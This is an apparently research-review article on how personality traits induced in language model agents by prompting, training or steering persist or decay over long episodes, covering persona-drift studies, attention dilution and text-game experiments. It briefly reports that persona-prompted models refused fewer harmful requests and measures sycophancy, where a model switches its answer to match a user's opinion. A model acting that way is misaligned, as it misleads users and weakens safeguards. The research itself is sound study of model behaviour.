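# Persistence and decay of induced personality traits in language model agents during long tasks

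## Induced traits in agents and how persistence is measured

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and systems that browse the web or trade shares in a simulation. A developer can give such an agent a personality trait, such as caution or boldness, often with a single sentence at the start of its instructions. It is less clear whether that sentence still affects the agent's choices a hundred actions later. Some researchers expect the trait to fade as the text the model must process grows. Others think the task influences the agent's choices more than the trait does, starting with the first action. Still others find that the actions of capable models do reflect the traits they were given.

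### The loop and the context

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a well-documented example. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the program first assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, which can take hundreds of tool calls. A step is one action and the environment's response to it, and an episode is one run from the first instruction to the last action.

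The context is all the text the model can see when it chooses its next action. At the start of a Codex episode, it contains a system message, tool definitions, general instructions, rules about which files the agent may change, any standing instructions from the developer or user, a note on the working folder, and finally the user's request. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a similar mixture for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which also uses project notes, saved memories and "skills", guides that the agent loads when it needs them. Anthropic's staff found single requests with conflicting instructions, such as to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. An instruction about personality is also part of the context, and some of the other instructions may conflict with it.

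Each step of a task adds text, so tool output accumulates after a persona stated at the start. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter list of items when it passes a set length. Codex keeps its general instructions in a separate field from the history, so a trait written there should survive compaction intact, while a trait stated in a user's message may survive only as far as the shorter list preserves it. A developer can also repeat the trait later in the episode, which is usually called a reminder, though some papers call it re-grounding or anchoring.

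### Inducing a trait

An induced trait is a behavioural tendency that someone deliberately gives a model, and a persona is a full character description containing one or more traits. Developers induce traits by prompting, training or steering. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on four open models.

Prompting places a description of the trait in the context, sometimes with examples of the behaviour. Training changes the model's weights, or a small set of extra weights, using text that displays the trait or pairs of texts that do and do not display it. Steering leaves the weights alone and alters the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it produces each word. To build a steering vector, a researcher can run the model on text that shows the trait and on text that shows its opposite, average the activations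 for each, and subtract one average from the other. The program then adds this vector *v* to the model's hidden state *h* at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + β · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The number β sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model towards the opposite trait. *Persona Matters* (2026) applies the same idea to writing and marking short answers, adding or subtracting the vector at a layer near the middle of each model.

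Prompting was the most consistently effective method in the comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues. Steering gave finer control over intensity, but large values of β ruined the text. Those tests used short exchanges, so they provide little evidence about long episodes. In long episodes, it could matter that a prompt sits at one place in the context, while trained weights and a steering vector act on every word the model produces, however long the context.

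Most studies take their traits from the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026) describes these as openness (willingness to try new experiences), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (cooperativeness and compassion) and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), and sets each agent high or low on every trait. Other studies choose something narrower, such as loss aversion. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into sixteen types by four either-or choices, also appears in this literature. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2026), for example, cites work on both the Big Five and the MBTI. Many psychologists object to the MBTI's types on the grounds that people vary along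 a scale rather than falling into two groups. A type label can still serve as a prompt, and its effect on an agent's behaviour does not depend on how well the types describe people.

### The trait effect

To measure persistence, a researcher needs two groups of agents that do the same task with opposite levels of the trait. Let *H*(*t*) be the mean of some behaviour at step *t* among agents with the trait set high, and *L*(*t*) the mean among agents with it set low. The trait effect is the gap between them:

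*g*(*t*) = *H*(*t*) − *L*(*t*)

Persistence at step *t* is *g*(*t*) / *g*(1), the share of the original gap that remains. A value of 1 means the gap is as wide as at the start, 0 means it has closed, and a negative value means it has reversed. Decay is a fall in the trait effect over the episode.

In a hypothetical experiment, one group of coding agents has a prompt that makes it careful, the other has a prompt that makes it careless, and the measured behaviour is the share of edits that an agent tests.

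| Invented case | Careful agents, early → late | Careless agents, early → late | Trait effect, early → late | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | 80% → 60% | 30% → 50% | 50 → 10 points | 0.2 |
| Drift without decay | 80% → 100% | 30% → 50% | 50 → 50 points | 1.0 |

In the upper row, the prompt's effect late in the episode is a fifth of what it was at the start. In the lower row, both groups' testing rates rise by 20 points, perhaps because the code has become fragile. This is drift, meaning a change in behaviour without any instruction to change, but the careful agents are still 50 points ahead. A researcher who watched only the careless group would see its rate rise from 30% to 50% in both rows and could not tell the two cases apart.

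A third group, with no persona, is needed to tell whether the agents in the upper row have returned to default assistant behaviour, the way the model acts without a persona. Both persona groups in that row converge on testing about 55% of their edits. If the agents without a persona also test about 55% late in the episode, it is reasonable to conclude that the persona groups have returned to the default. If the agents without a persona test 85%, the persona groups have converged on a different rate.

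The ratio can also be misleading. When the initial gap is tiny, noise dominates, so a gap that goes from 2 points to 4 gives an unreliable persistence of 2. A gap can also close because the measure has reached its maximum, since no agent can test more than 100% of its edits. Late steps also have to offer the same kind of choice as early ones, because an agent that has finished editing has nothing left to test, regardless of its prompt.

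### Absent, faded or unhelpful

If a trait is not having its intended effect at step 100, it may never have been induced, it may have been induced and then faded, or it may have persisted but suited the situation badly. These problems need different remedies, and a reminder helps only if the trait has faded or is one the model can express.

A trading experiment by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *THEATRON*, contains two of these outcomes. Four models traded Apple or Tesla shares over 102 days of real 2025 market data. Each day the model saw the price, news, company filings and the result of its previous decision, and chose to buy, hold or sell. Some agents had a loss-averse persona, and the researchers checked for the behaviour they expected of it, a greater tendency to hold after a loss than after a gain, relative to agents without a persona. The difference went the expected way in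 only two of eight combinations of model and share, and none of the eight was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The persona had certainly done something, because every persona changed the pattern of trades compared with no persona. It just had not reliably produced loss aversion. (The test pools whole episodes, so it cannot rule out a brief effect at the start.)

The overconfident persona had the opposite problem. With it, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash made the same 102 decisions in all five of its basic Tesla runs, buying every day regardless of the news, and lost about 9%, the same as the share. The trait persisted perfectly, but Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because the model had reduced the persona to one repeated action. A trait that persists can also be useful. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026),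 models with high openness outperformed models with low openness on seven of eight benchmarks.

The clearest cases so far of a trait taking hold and then fading come from conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that seven models kept to their personas less and less as dialogues grew longer, especially when the dialogue had a goal, and moved back towards their baseline behaviour. This result does not show whether tool-using agents do the same.

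### Answers, wording and actions

All of this depends on which behaviour goes into *g*(*t*). Researchers have used answers to personality questionnaires, the wording of what the model writes, and the actions it takes. Questionnaires take by far the least work. The model reads a statement about itself and rates its agreement from 1 to 5. The method has a good record with people. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) notes that Big Five scores predict outcomes including divorce and mortality.

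A persona readily changes a model's wording. Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, had a GPT model play an extraverted or an introverted buyer in a dispute over a refund. Forms of "you" made up 3.82% of the extravert's words and 1.06% of the introvert's, and the introvert used more tentative language. Of the 15 word categories in their negotiation results, 14 differed in the direction expected from research on people. But an agent can write boldly and still act cautiously, for example by running every test before it changes a file, so the evidence that matters for an agent is in its tool calls, plans and trade-offs.

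*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's questionnaire answers indicate how it acts. The researchers gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, then set them tasks from experimental psychology. In the risk task, a model stated how many of 32 face-down cards it would turn over. Most cards could add points, but a bad one deducted points and ended the game. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposite opinion attached, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and a model's honesty about its own confidence. Each model ran 27 times per condition, with three repetitions of each combination of three system prompts and three levels of randomness.

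About 24% of the links between a trait score and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that human studies would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but when all links are counted, significant or not, only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, matching the human direction 82% of the time.

The researchers then induced traits with prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They tested how well the score on each measure predicted whether the persona was present, where a regression coefficient near zero meant that it did not. For the agreeable persona, the coefficient was 3.95 on self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 on sycophancy (p = 0.67). A disciplined persona raised self-reported self-regulation but had no detectable effect on risk-taking. Across three styles of prompt,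 the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was significant at the upper end. Measuring the trait effect by questionnaire would therefore have produced a very large estimate, even though the personas barely changed the models' actions.

That is strong evidence against questionnaires but much weaker evidence about agents, because the models were not reasoning models, they had no tools, and the card task ended in a single number. The Big Five may also have been the wrong choice of traits, since broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

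*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, addressed this objection in 11 models. It replaced general statements with questions about the behaviour itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. When the questions and task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty with an average correlation of about 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the best Big Five traits. When the task was in a separate conversation, the answers still predicted behaviour in only two of the 11 models. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Personas made the answers more consistent across conversations but did not make them predict behaviour in any of the other nine models.

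For some behaviours, an agent's answers about its traits seem to predict what it does later because they are in its context and influence it. This complicates checking a trait halfway through an episode. Asking an agent at step 50 how careful it is would add new talk of carefulness to its context, which could remind it to be careful.

Models' self-reports also match their behaviour poorly when the questions are designed for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as needless refusals and disclaimers, and compared the models' answers with human ratings of their written replies. The average correlation was 0.09. For guardedness, the quality that human raters judged most reliably, it was −0.14. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found a similarly weak relationship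 between agents' Big Five answers and their behaviour on real-world tasks, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11.

Personas can still affect an agent's actions. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gave agents personas of varying boldness, had them repeatedly choose locations under threat from a predator, and estimated each agent's appetite for risk from its choices alone. The estimate rose with the boldness of the persona, with a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 for personas that described attitudes to risk and 0.88 for personas in Big Five terms. However, the Big Five personas moved risk-taking over a narrower range and unintentionally changed how the agents learned. Some of the gap in *The Personality Illusion* may therefore come from pairing a broad trait with a narrow task. A model told to be "agreeable" has to work out what agreeableness implies for a moral dilemma,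 which requires much more inference than applying a prompt about risk to a risky choice.

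## The view that a trait fades as the context grows

Researchers who expect traits to fade think that with each new message or tool result, a persona described at the start of the context has less influence on what the model does next. Almost all of their evidence comes from chatbots, and the earliest of it comes from models that are now several generations old.

### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, one playing the user and the other being tested. Each had its own system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The user copy might be told to be joyful, for example, while the tested copy was told to reply only in French. The user copy opened with a random question, and the two talked for eight rounds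 of one message each.

To check the tested copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the user's message at that point in the transcript with a fixed test question and generated a new answer. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The test answers never entered the conversation, so the testing could not reinforce the model's instructions.

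The benchmark contains 100 system prompts of five kinds: languages to speak, formats for answers, facts to remember, ways of answering multiple-choice questions, and characters to play. In 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could infer only from the partner's messages. Only the character prompts resemble personality traits, so this is mainly a study of instruction following.

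### Attention and dilution

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, each of the model's many attention heads computes a weighted sum over all the tokens so far:

output(*t*) = Σ α(*t*, *j*) · *v*(*j*), for *j* = 1 to *t*

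Here *v*(*j*) is a list of numbers carrying information from token *j*, and α(*t*, *j*) is the weight on that token. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so extra weight on one token has to come from the others. The researchers call the total weight on the system prompt's tokens π(*t*).

If a head spread its weight evenly, π(*t*) would equal the prompt's share of the context. A 500-token persona would get 10% of the weight in a 5,000-token context and 0.5% in a 100,000-token one. The share would also shrink as the model wrote, falling from 10% to about 8.3% over a 1,000-token reply that began at 5,000 tokens.

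In 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B, π(*t*) in one attention head stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one reply and the next. The model's replies lengthen the context too, so the number of tokens alone cannot explain the decline.

Li and colleagues offer a geometric account. A model represents each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the points for the system prompt lie in a narrow cone. In a simplified model, they prove that tokens the model generates itself stay close to this cone, while text from another source can point in other directions and widen it. They also prove that random tokens would almost certainly fill the whole space once they outnumbered its dimensions by slightly more than four to one. LLaMA2-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times what the Llama 2 models can read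 at once. Real messages are far from random, so the proof suggests why outside text might matter but is little help in estimating how quickly a prompt would lose its effect.

If the pattern holds for agents, it would matter more than simple dilution. Tool results are text that the model did not write, so every step could cause another drop in attention, whereas the model's own reasoning might reduce it very little, even when long. Li and colleagues did not test tools, though. They measured attention in a single head of the 7-billion-parameter model, while their main drift results come from the 70-billion-parameter one. They also say they observed only that attention decay and drift occur together, not that one causes the other.

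The researchers tried an intervention called split-softmax. At every attention operation, it raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The method needs no training, but the developer must have access to the model's internals. It made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its prompt more closely but lowered its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and stronger settings lowered them further. For a given loss on MMLU, split-softmax did as well as or better than repeating the system prompt, on average over a whole conversation. However, repetition did better in the later rounds, which matter most for a long task.

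The success of split-softmax only modestly supports the attention hypothesis, because putting more weight on a prompt would probably make a model follow it more closely whatever caused the drift.

### Personas over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, extended the test from eight rounds to more than a hundred. It covered a small and a large version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and also Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and also ran without a persona.

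In the persona-directed dialogues, an interviewer asked about the character's life, values and ambitions. The goal-oriented dialogues used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. Each model's longest dialogue ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within the model's context limit, so the persona never dropped out of the context.

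The researchers asked the same test questions at ten evenly spaced points in each dialogue, including the very start, so they could compare answers after histories of different lengths. They also rated the dialogues for knowledge of the character's background, for style, and for slips such as a mention of being a language model. Another model did the grading, and an author checked 250 of its ratings.

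| Measure | Persona-directed dialogues | Goal-oriented dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the dialogue itself | Significantly below the start only in the last rounds | Below the start from round 7 onwards |
| Big Five profile | Moves away from the character's and towards the no-persona profile | Ends up closer still to the no-persona profile |
| Questions about the character's life and expertise | Worse than at the start at every later point | The same, with no significant difference between the two kinds |
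| General requests | Improve towards the no-persona level | Improve, then get worse |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Rise | Rise less |

This study is persuasive because it included runs without a persona. These runs help distinguish a fading persona from the general decline in quality that models often show in long contexts. The characters' answers moved towards those of the same model without a persona. At the start, the characters refused fewer harmful requests than the plain model did, but this gap closed as the dialogue went on. The researchers also searched for word patterns that distinguished the characters' answers from the plain model's, and found 41% fewer at the end than at the start. Larger models lost less of their personas, but the loss was still significant in the largest.

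(The results for general requests deserve less trust. The human checker and the grading model agreed only slightly more often than chance on those, partly because many pairs of answers were equally good.)

The contrast between the two kinds of dialogue remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens, so the content of the context matters as well as its length. However, the contrast is much clearer in the dialogues themselves than in the answers to identical test questions, and the kind of dialogue made no significant difference to answers about the character's life. Part of the gap may therefore come from what the model is asked to write about at that moment. A request for shortbread, for example, gives a model playing a vampire little opportunity to express the character. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of dialogue did not differ significantly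 until round 14.

These personas also combine traits with biographies and catchphrases. The Big Five measure comes closest to measuring traits in this study, but it cannot be used to estimate a trait's effect because the characters are not pairs of opposites.

### Steeper declines in 2026

Researchers in Berlin have run tests that come closer to isolating one trait. In the first, reported in *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues gave seven models a persona with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, such as distractibility and impulsiveness. Each model then talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner and filled in a questionnaire about its symptoms at three points. Three of the seven models also rated the conversations, without seeing the persona prompts, on an observer's version of the questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36.

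The models' descriptions of themselves barely changed between turn 6 and turn 18. Observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom persona and rose by 0.2 for the low-symptom one, so the gap between the two narrowed by about 3.7 points. In a separate test with a single written story, the gap was nearly 20 points. If the conversations had a similar gap at turn 6, about four-fifths of it remained at turn 18. Ratings for the high-symptom persona fell by 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 but by only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The observers rated all the turns so far, not just the latest ones, which probably hid some of the decline.

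The same group found a much larger drop later in the year. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B in conversations of 28 turns, half of them the model's own. The experiment was mainly a comparison of reminders, but in the 200 conversations without any, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale of 0 to 54. This time the observers saw only the latest four turns. The experiment had no low-symptom group, but if one had stayed near zero, as it did in *Stable Personas*, persistence at the end would have been about 0.28.

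Ratings fell fastest early on, with roughly 8 of the 20 points lost between turns 4 and 8, as implied by the later decline of about 2.4 points every four turns. This fits simple dilution, which predicts the fastest losses at the start, when a few hundred tokens of conversation are enough to halve the persona's share of the context. But the same pattern could also appear if a student telling a friend about the school day mentions the most striking symptoms first and then runs out of them.

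The steady self-descriptions count against the view that the persona simply gets lost, because a model that could no longer use its persona should have trouble reporting it. Attention can explain this, because the weights depend on what the model is doing. A question about distractibility may direct weight back to the part of the prompt that describes it, while a friend's question about lunch does not. On this account, the persona is still available late in a conversation, but the conversation prompts the model to use it less and less often.

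Leins and colleagues (2026) cite Robinette and colleagues' *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (2026), which found that several kinds of model comply less with instructions as a conversation gets longer. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, cite Luo and Laban's *SPASM* (2026) for the claim that personas drift towards an average identity as the context grows. Robinette and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, studied instruction following, while Luo and Laban studied personas. The distinction matters because an instruction to answer in French applies to every reply and a program can check it, whereas a trait has to be interpreted in each situation and is irrelevant in some.

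### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that drift keeps building up. They compare the model under test with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which sees the same conversation along with the original goal. At each turn *t*, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. The divergence *D*(*t*) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and it is 0 when they are identical. The paper then proposes that divergence changes like this:

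*D*(*t* + 1) = *D*(*t*) + *f*(*D*(*t*)) + noise − δ(*t*)

The function *f* is the systematic change in divergence from one turn to the next, and δ(*t*) is the effect of any reminder. If *f* is positive when divergence is low and negative when it is high, divergence will settle around a level *D*\* where *f* is zero. The noise will keep it fluctuating around that level, and reminders will lower the level.

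In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for increasingly incompatible changes, such as adding a personal anecdote. Another used τ-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks in shopping and air travel. The models under test played the customer, and a separate agent operated the booking and ordering tools. In both settings, divergence fluctuated without a lasting rise. In τ-bench, the three models' average divergence was between 5.8 and 6.9. Another model rated how well the customers stuck to their profiles and goals, and its ratings were stable or slightly better in later turns.

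To test for a pull towards equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes in the rewriting task:

*D*(*t* + 1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b* · *D*(*t*)

A negative *b* means that high divergence tends to be followed by a fall. The line crosses zero at the equilibrium level, *D*\* = −*a*/*b*. Without reminders, *b* was −1.05 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and −1.43 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, giving equilibrium levels of 14.8 and 20.4.

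These slopes are weaker evidence of a restoring force than they appear. If divergence at each turn were a random draw around a fixed average μ, independent of the turn before, the expected change would be μ − *D*(*t*), a straight line with a slope of exactly −1. Noise alone would therefore produce a slope near −1. One of the other fits is inconsistent with the theory. With reminders, *b* for the 8B model was −2.44, so under the fitted equation any distance from equilibrium would grow by 44% per turn and change sign each time. The data suggest that divergence was not climbing over these short conversations, but they do not show that a restoring force kept it stable.

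A flat divergence would not prove that a trait had survived, either. The reference model reads the same growing conversation, so if both models lost a trait at the same rate, the distance between them would stay the same. A trait effect can also level off after most of it has gone, for example by falling from 50 points to 10 and staying there. The disagreement with people who expect fading is then about how much of the effect remains once it levels off, which a study that measures distance from GPT-4.1 cannot determine.

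Leins and colleagues did not see the decline level off by turn 28. They note that they measured something different, and suggest that the goal may keep coming up in customer-service conversations because the other speaker has to ask about the order or the flight. Nothing in their own conversations restated the student's persona.

### From conversations to tasks

The most serious objection to applying this evidence to agents is that nearly all of it comes from dialogue. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) show how much the form of a dialogue can matter. Five models with the ADHD personas each had nine-round conversations. In one version, the partner chatted freely about the school day. In the other, it followed a script about lectures, group work and homework, with two standard follow-up questions on each. Observers' ratings drifted in the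 free conversations, and the script reduced this drift by up to 97% over the same number of rounds.

Some of the decline in free conversation may come from having fewer opportunities to show the trait. A distractible student who is asked about homework can describe losing it. When the conversation moves on, the same student may seem less distractible only because distraction has not come up. Many agents get such opportunities constantly. A coding agent has to decide whether to run the tests after every edit, so a trait like carefulness stays relevant for the whole episode, and results from conversations could overstate how quickly it fades.

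The goal-oriented dialogues in *Persistent Personas?* seem to support the opposite conclusion, since personas faded faster in them than in the interviews and they are more like an agent's work. The two results are compatible if a recurring task sustains the traits it uses and displaces others. In that case, how often an agent's work uses the trait would matter more than the length of the context.

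*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were "extremely robust" at keeping facts and instructions through a long, noisy conversation, but it mostly tested information retrieval, so it does not settle whether traits fade. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a contrary example, in which a model told to begin every reply with the letter "r" did so at turn 1 but not at turns 4 and 10. That example is a single conversation, and the instruction is unrelated to personality.

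Figures from long interactions can also give a false impression of fading. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models narrate interactive stories while an adversarial player tried to break the plot. The best model, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a contradiction in only 42% of runs. But because each run ended at the first confirmed contradiction, the proportion of surviving runs would fall over time even if the narrator were as reliable at turn 20 as at turn 1. A constant 4.2% chance of contradiction at each turn would produce the same 42% figure.

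The dialogue studies also measure what a model writes, and much of the loss they count is a change in voice. One of the characters in *Persistent Personas?* is Gaston, a conceited hunter. A model playing him would lose points for style if it stopped boasting, even if it still took risks as he would.

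## The view that the task outweighs the trait from the first step

Some researchers think the task determines most of what an agent does from the first step. If a careful agent and a careless agent behave alike at step 100, they may have behaved almost as alike at step 1, so a trait can seem to have faded when it never had much influence. This account and the fading account both predict a small trait effect at step 100, but the effect at step 1, *g*(1), should be large if traits fade and already small if the task determines most behavior from the start.

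The main evidence for the second account comes from *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026), which changed the story around a task while keeping the task almost the same.

### One game, three stories

The researchers built three text games in which the agent plays a student investigating a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer with an urgent IT ticket, or a detective investigating a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each game has six locations and four stages, which take the agent from the general category of the problem to its resolution. At each turn, the agent picks from a menu of four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test or moving to another location. It can use each source only once per stage and has a limited number of turns, so it has to be selective.

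The ten personas come from theories of learning styles. One is methodical, one commits quickly, one likes to learn by talking to people, and one looks for the big picture. Each agent received a persona description of about 80 words, which was identical in all three stories, and a reminder of a sentence or two at every stage. Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) played seven scenarios of each game three times with each persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

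The story changed the models' behaviour a great deal, as GPT-4o's averages show:

| Share of GPT-4o's actions | Disease outbreak | IT fault | Diamond theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

The other two models also talked most in the outbreak, read most in the IT game and tested most in the theft. Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors. They suggest that models absorb them from training text, in which medicine involves consultations and IT involves documentation. To test this, they wrote a fourth game about a kitchen inspector and predicted in advance that it would produce more talking than the average of the other three. It did, by 21% to 18%. They also replaced the names of the actions with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA. In the outbreak game, talking then rose from 31% to 52% of GPT-4o's actions,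 so the names of the actions were not what had prompted it. (That test had only 21 sessions.)

The models might have been adapting to what each game rewarded. The evidence for this is clearest in the IT game, where sessions with more reading succeeded more often, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.35. In the other two games, the models did not reliably choose what worked. The favoured action had a significant negative correlation with success in three of the six combinations of model and game, a significant positive correlation in one, and no clear relationship in two. The paper's abstract calls the models' priors in both of these games harmful, which is a little stronger than the results support.

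### Differences between stories and within one

To compare the story with the persona, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in each action each of them explained:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation (η²) in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Because the two shares cannot add up to more than 1, the persona explained at most about a sixth of the variation in any of these actions. The persona explained more than the story only for Llama's share of moves, where η² was 0.25 for the persona and 0.21 for the story.

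This comparison is weaker evidence against the influence of traits than it seems, because it pools agents from different stories. Within a single story, the persona's average η² reached 0.64, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. The two results are compatible. For example, if personas in the IT game were to move the share of talking between 2% and 14%, that could account for most of the variation within the game and still be small compared with the 23-point difference between the IT and outbreak games.

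The figures from within one story are more relevant to persistence, because an agent that starts an episode fixing software is usually still doing so at the end. Across games, the story can explain 31 times as much variation as the persona even when *g*(1) is large in every game.

The ratio also depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. All ten personas wanted to solve the case, and none was lazy or reckless. The trait had the larger effect in the predator experiment in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, where agents chose among nine locations of increasing risk and reward. Without a persona, the average choice was location 5.0 with a less dangerous predator and 3.5 with a more dangerous one. Across the personas in the main experiment, the average ranged from 3.1 for the most cautious to 7.2 for the boldest. With two even more cautious wordings, every agent stayed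 at the safest location on every trial, whichever predator it faced. However, changing the predator alters the task less than replacing a hospital drama with a help desk does. Whether the task or the trait matters more therefore depends on how far each of them varies.

### Recognising a persona in another story

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict an agent's persona from 16 features of its behaviour, such as the share of actions spent talking and the number of locations visited. When they trained and tested it on the same story, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 39% across stories, compared with 10% by chance. It correctly identified the sociable persona in 90.5% of IT sessions. When they trained it on one story and tested it on another, its accuracy fell to 10.4%.

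The 10.4% result is good evidence that nobody can identify a persona from its behaviour without knowing what is normal for the task, but it is only weak evidence that the trait effect disappeared. In four of the six pairings of stories, the classifier labelled at least 71% of sessions as the sociable persona, which suggests that the overall shift in behaviour between stories had confused it. For example, all ten personas could talk more in the outbreak game while the sociable one still talked the most. A classifier that had learned from the IT game how much talking counts as a lot would then mislabel most of them, even though the differences between personas remained.

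Their consistency index handles this better, because it first removes each story's average. For each feature, it converts the persona's behaviour into a *z*-score:

*z* = (this persona's average − average of all ten personas) / standard deviation across personas

If the ten personas spend 30% of their actions talking in the outbreak game, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a persona that talks 40% of the time scores +2. If the average in the IT game is 6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a persona at 8% scores +1. The index then correlates the persona's *z*-scores in one story with its *z*-scores in another, and averages the correlations over the three pairs of stories. Here is an invented example with three features instead of 16, listed in the order talking, reading, testing:

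| Invented persona | Outbreak | IT fault | Theft | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | +2, −1, −1 | +1, −1, 0 | +2, −2, 0 | 0.91 |
| Big-picture | +1, −1, 0 | −1, 0, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | −0.50 |

The sociable persona's three correlations are 0.87, 0.87 and 1.00. It talks more and reads less than the other personas in every story, though by varying amounts. The big-picture persona stands out in a different way in each story, and all three of its correlations are −0.50.

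In the real data, the sociable persona had the highest average index across the three models, 0.44, and the big-picture persona averaged −0.13. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels, the index exceeded 0.33 only 5% of the time. Five personas exceeded 0.33 with Llama, one with GPT-OSS and none with GPT-4o. The same persona could also score high with one model and low with another, as the confident, decisive one did with Llama (0.73) and GPT-OSS (−0.15).

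The index is a correlation, so it ignores size. A persona whose *z*-scores all shrank to a tenth of their original values in a new story would still get a perfect score. The index also penalises a persona for expressing one trait through different actions. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) draws on an old idea in personality psychology, that one trait can lead to different actions which serve the same purpose. An agreeable person may reassure someone in one situation and compromise in another. Similarly, a methodical agent might read more logs in the IT game and check more alibis in the mansion. The index would count that as inconsistency, although most people would call it the same trait.

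### Behavioural anchors

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between personas to behavioural anchors, words in a trait description that point to an action the agent can take. "Prefers learning through conversation" points to the talk action in every story. "High-level thinking" does not favour reading, talking or testing, so the model has to interpret it in each game, and the story can easily determine that interpretation.

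A rewritten version of the sociable persona and its reminder tested whether anchors cause consistency. It avoided words such as "conversation" and "discussion" and instead valued "collaborative epistemic exchange" and "intersubjective knowledge construction". GPT-4o played 63 sessions with each version, and the index fell from 0.22 with the original to 0.01 with the rewrite. The *z*-score for talking fell from 0.88 to 0.34 in the IT game and from 0.72 to 0.15 in the theft.

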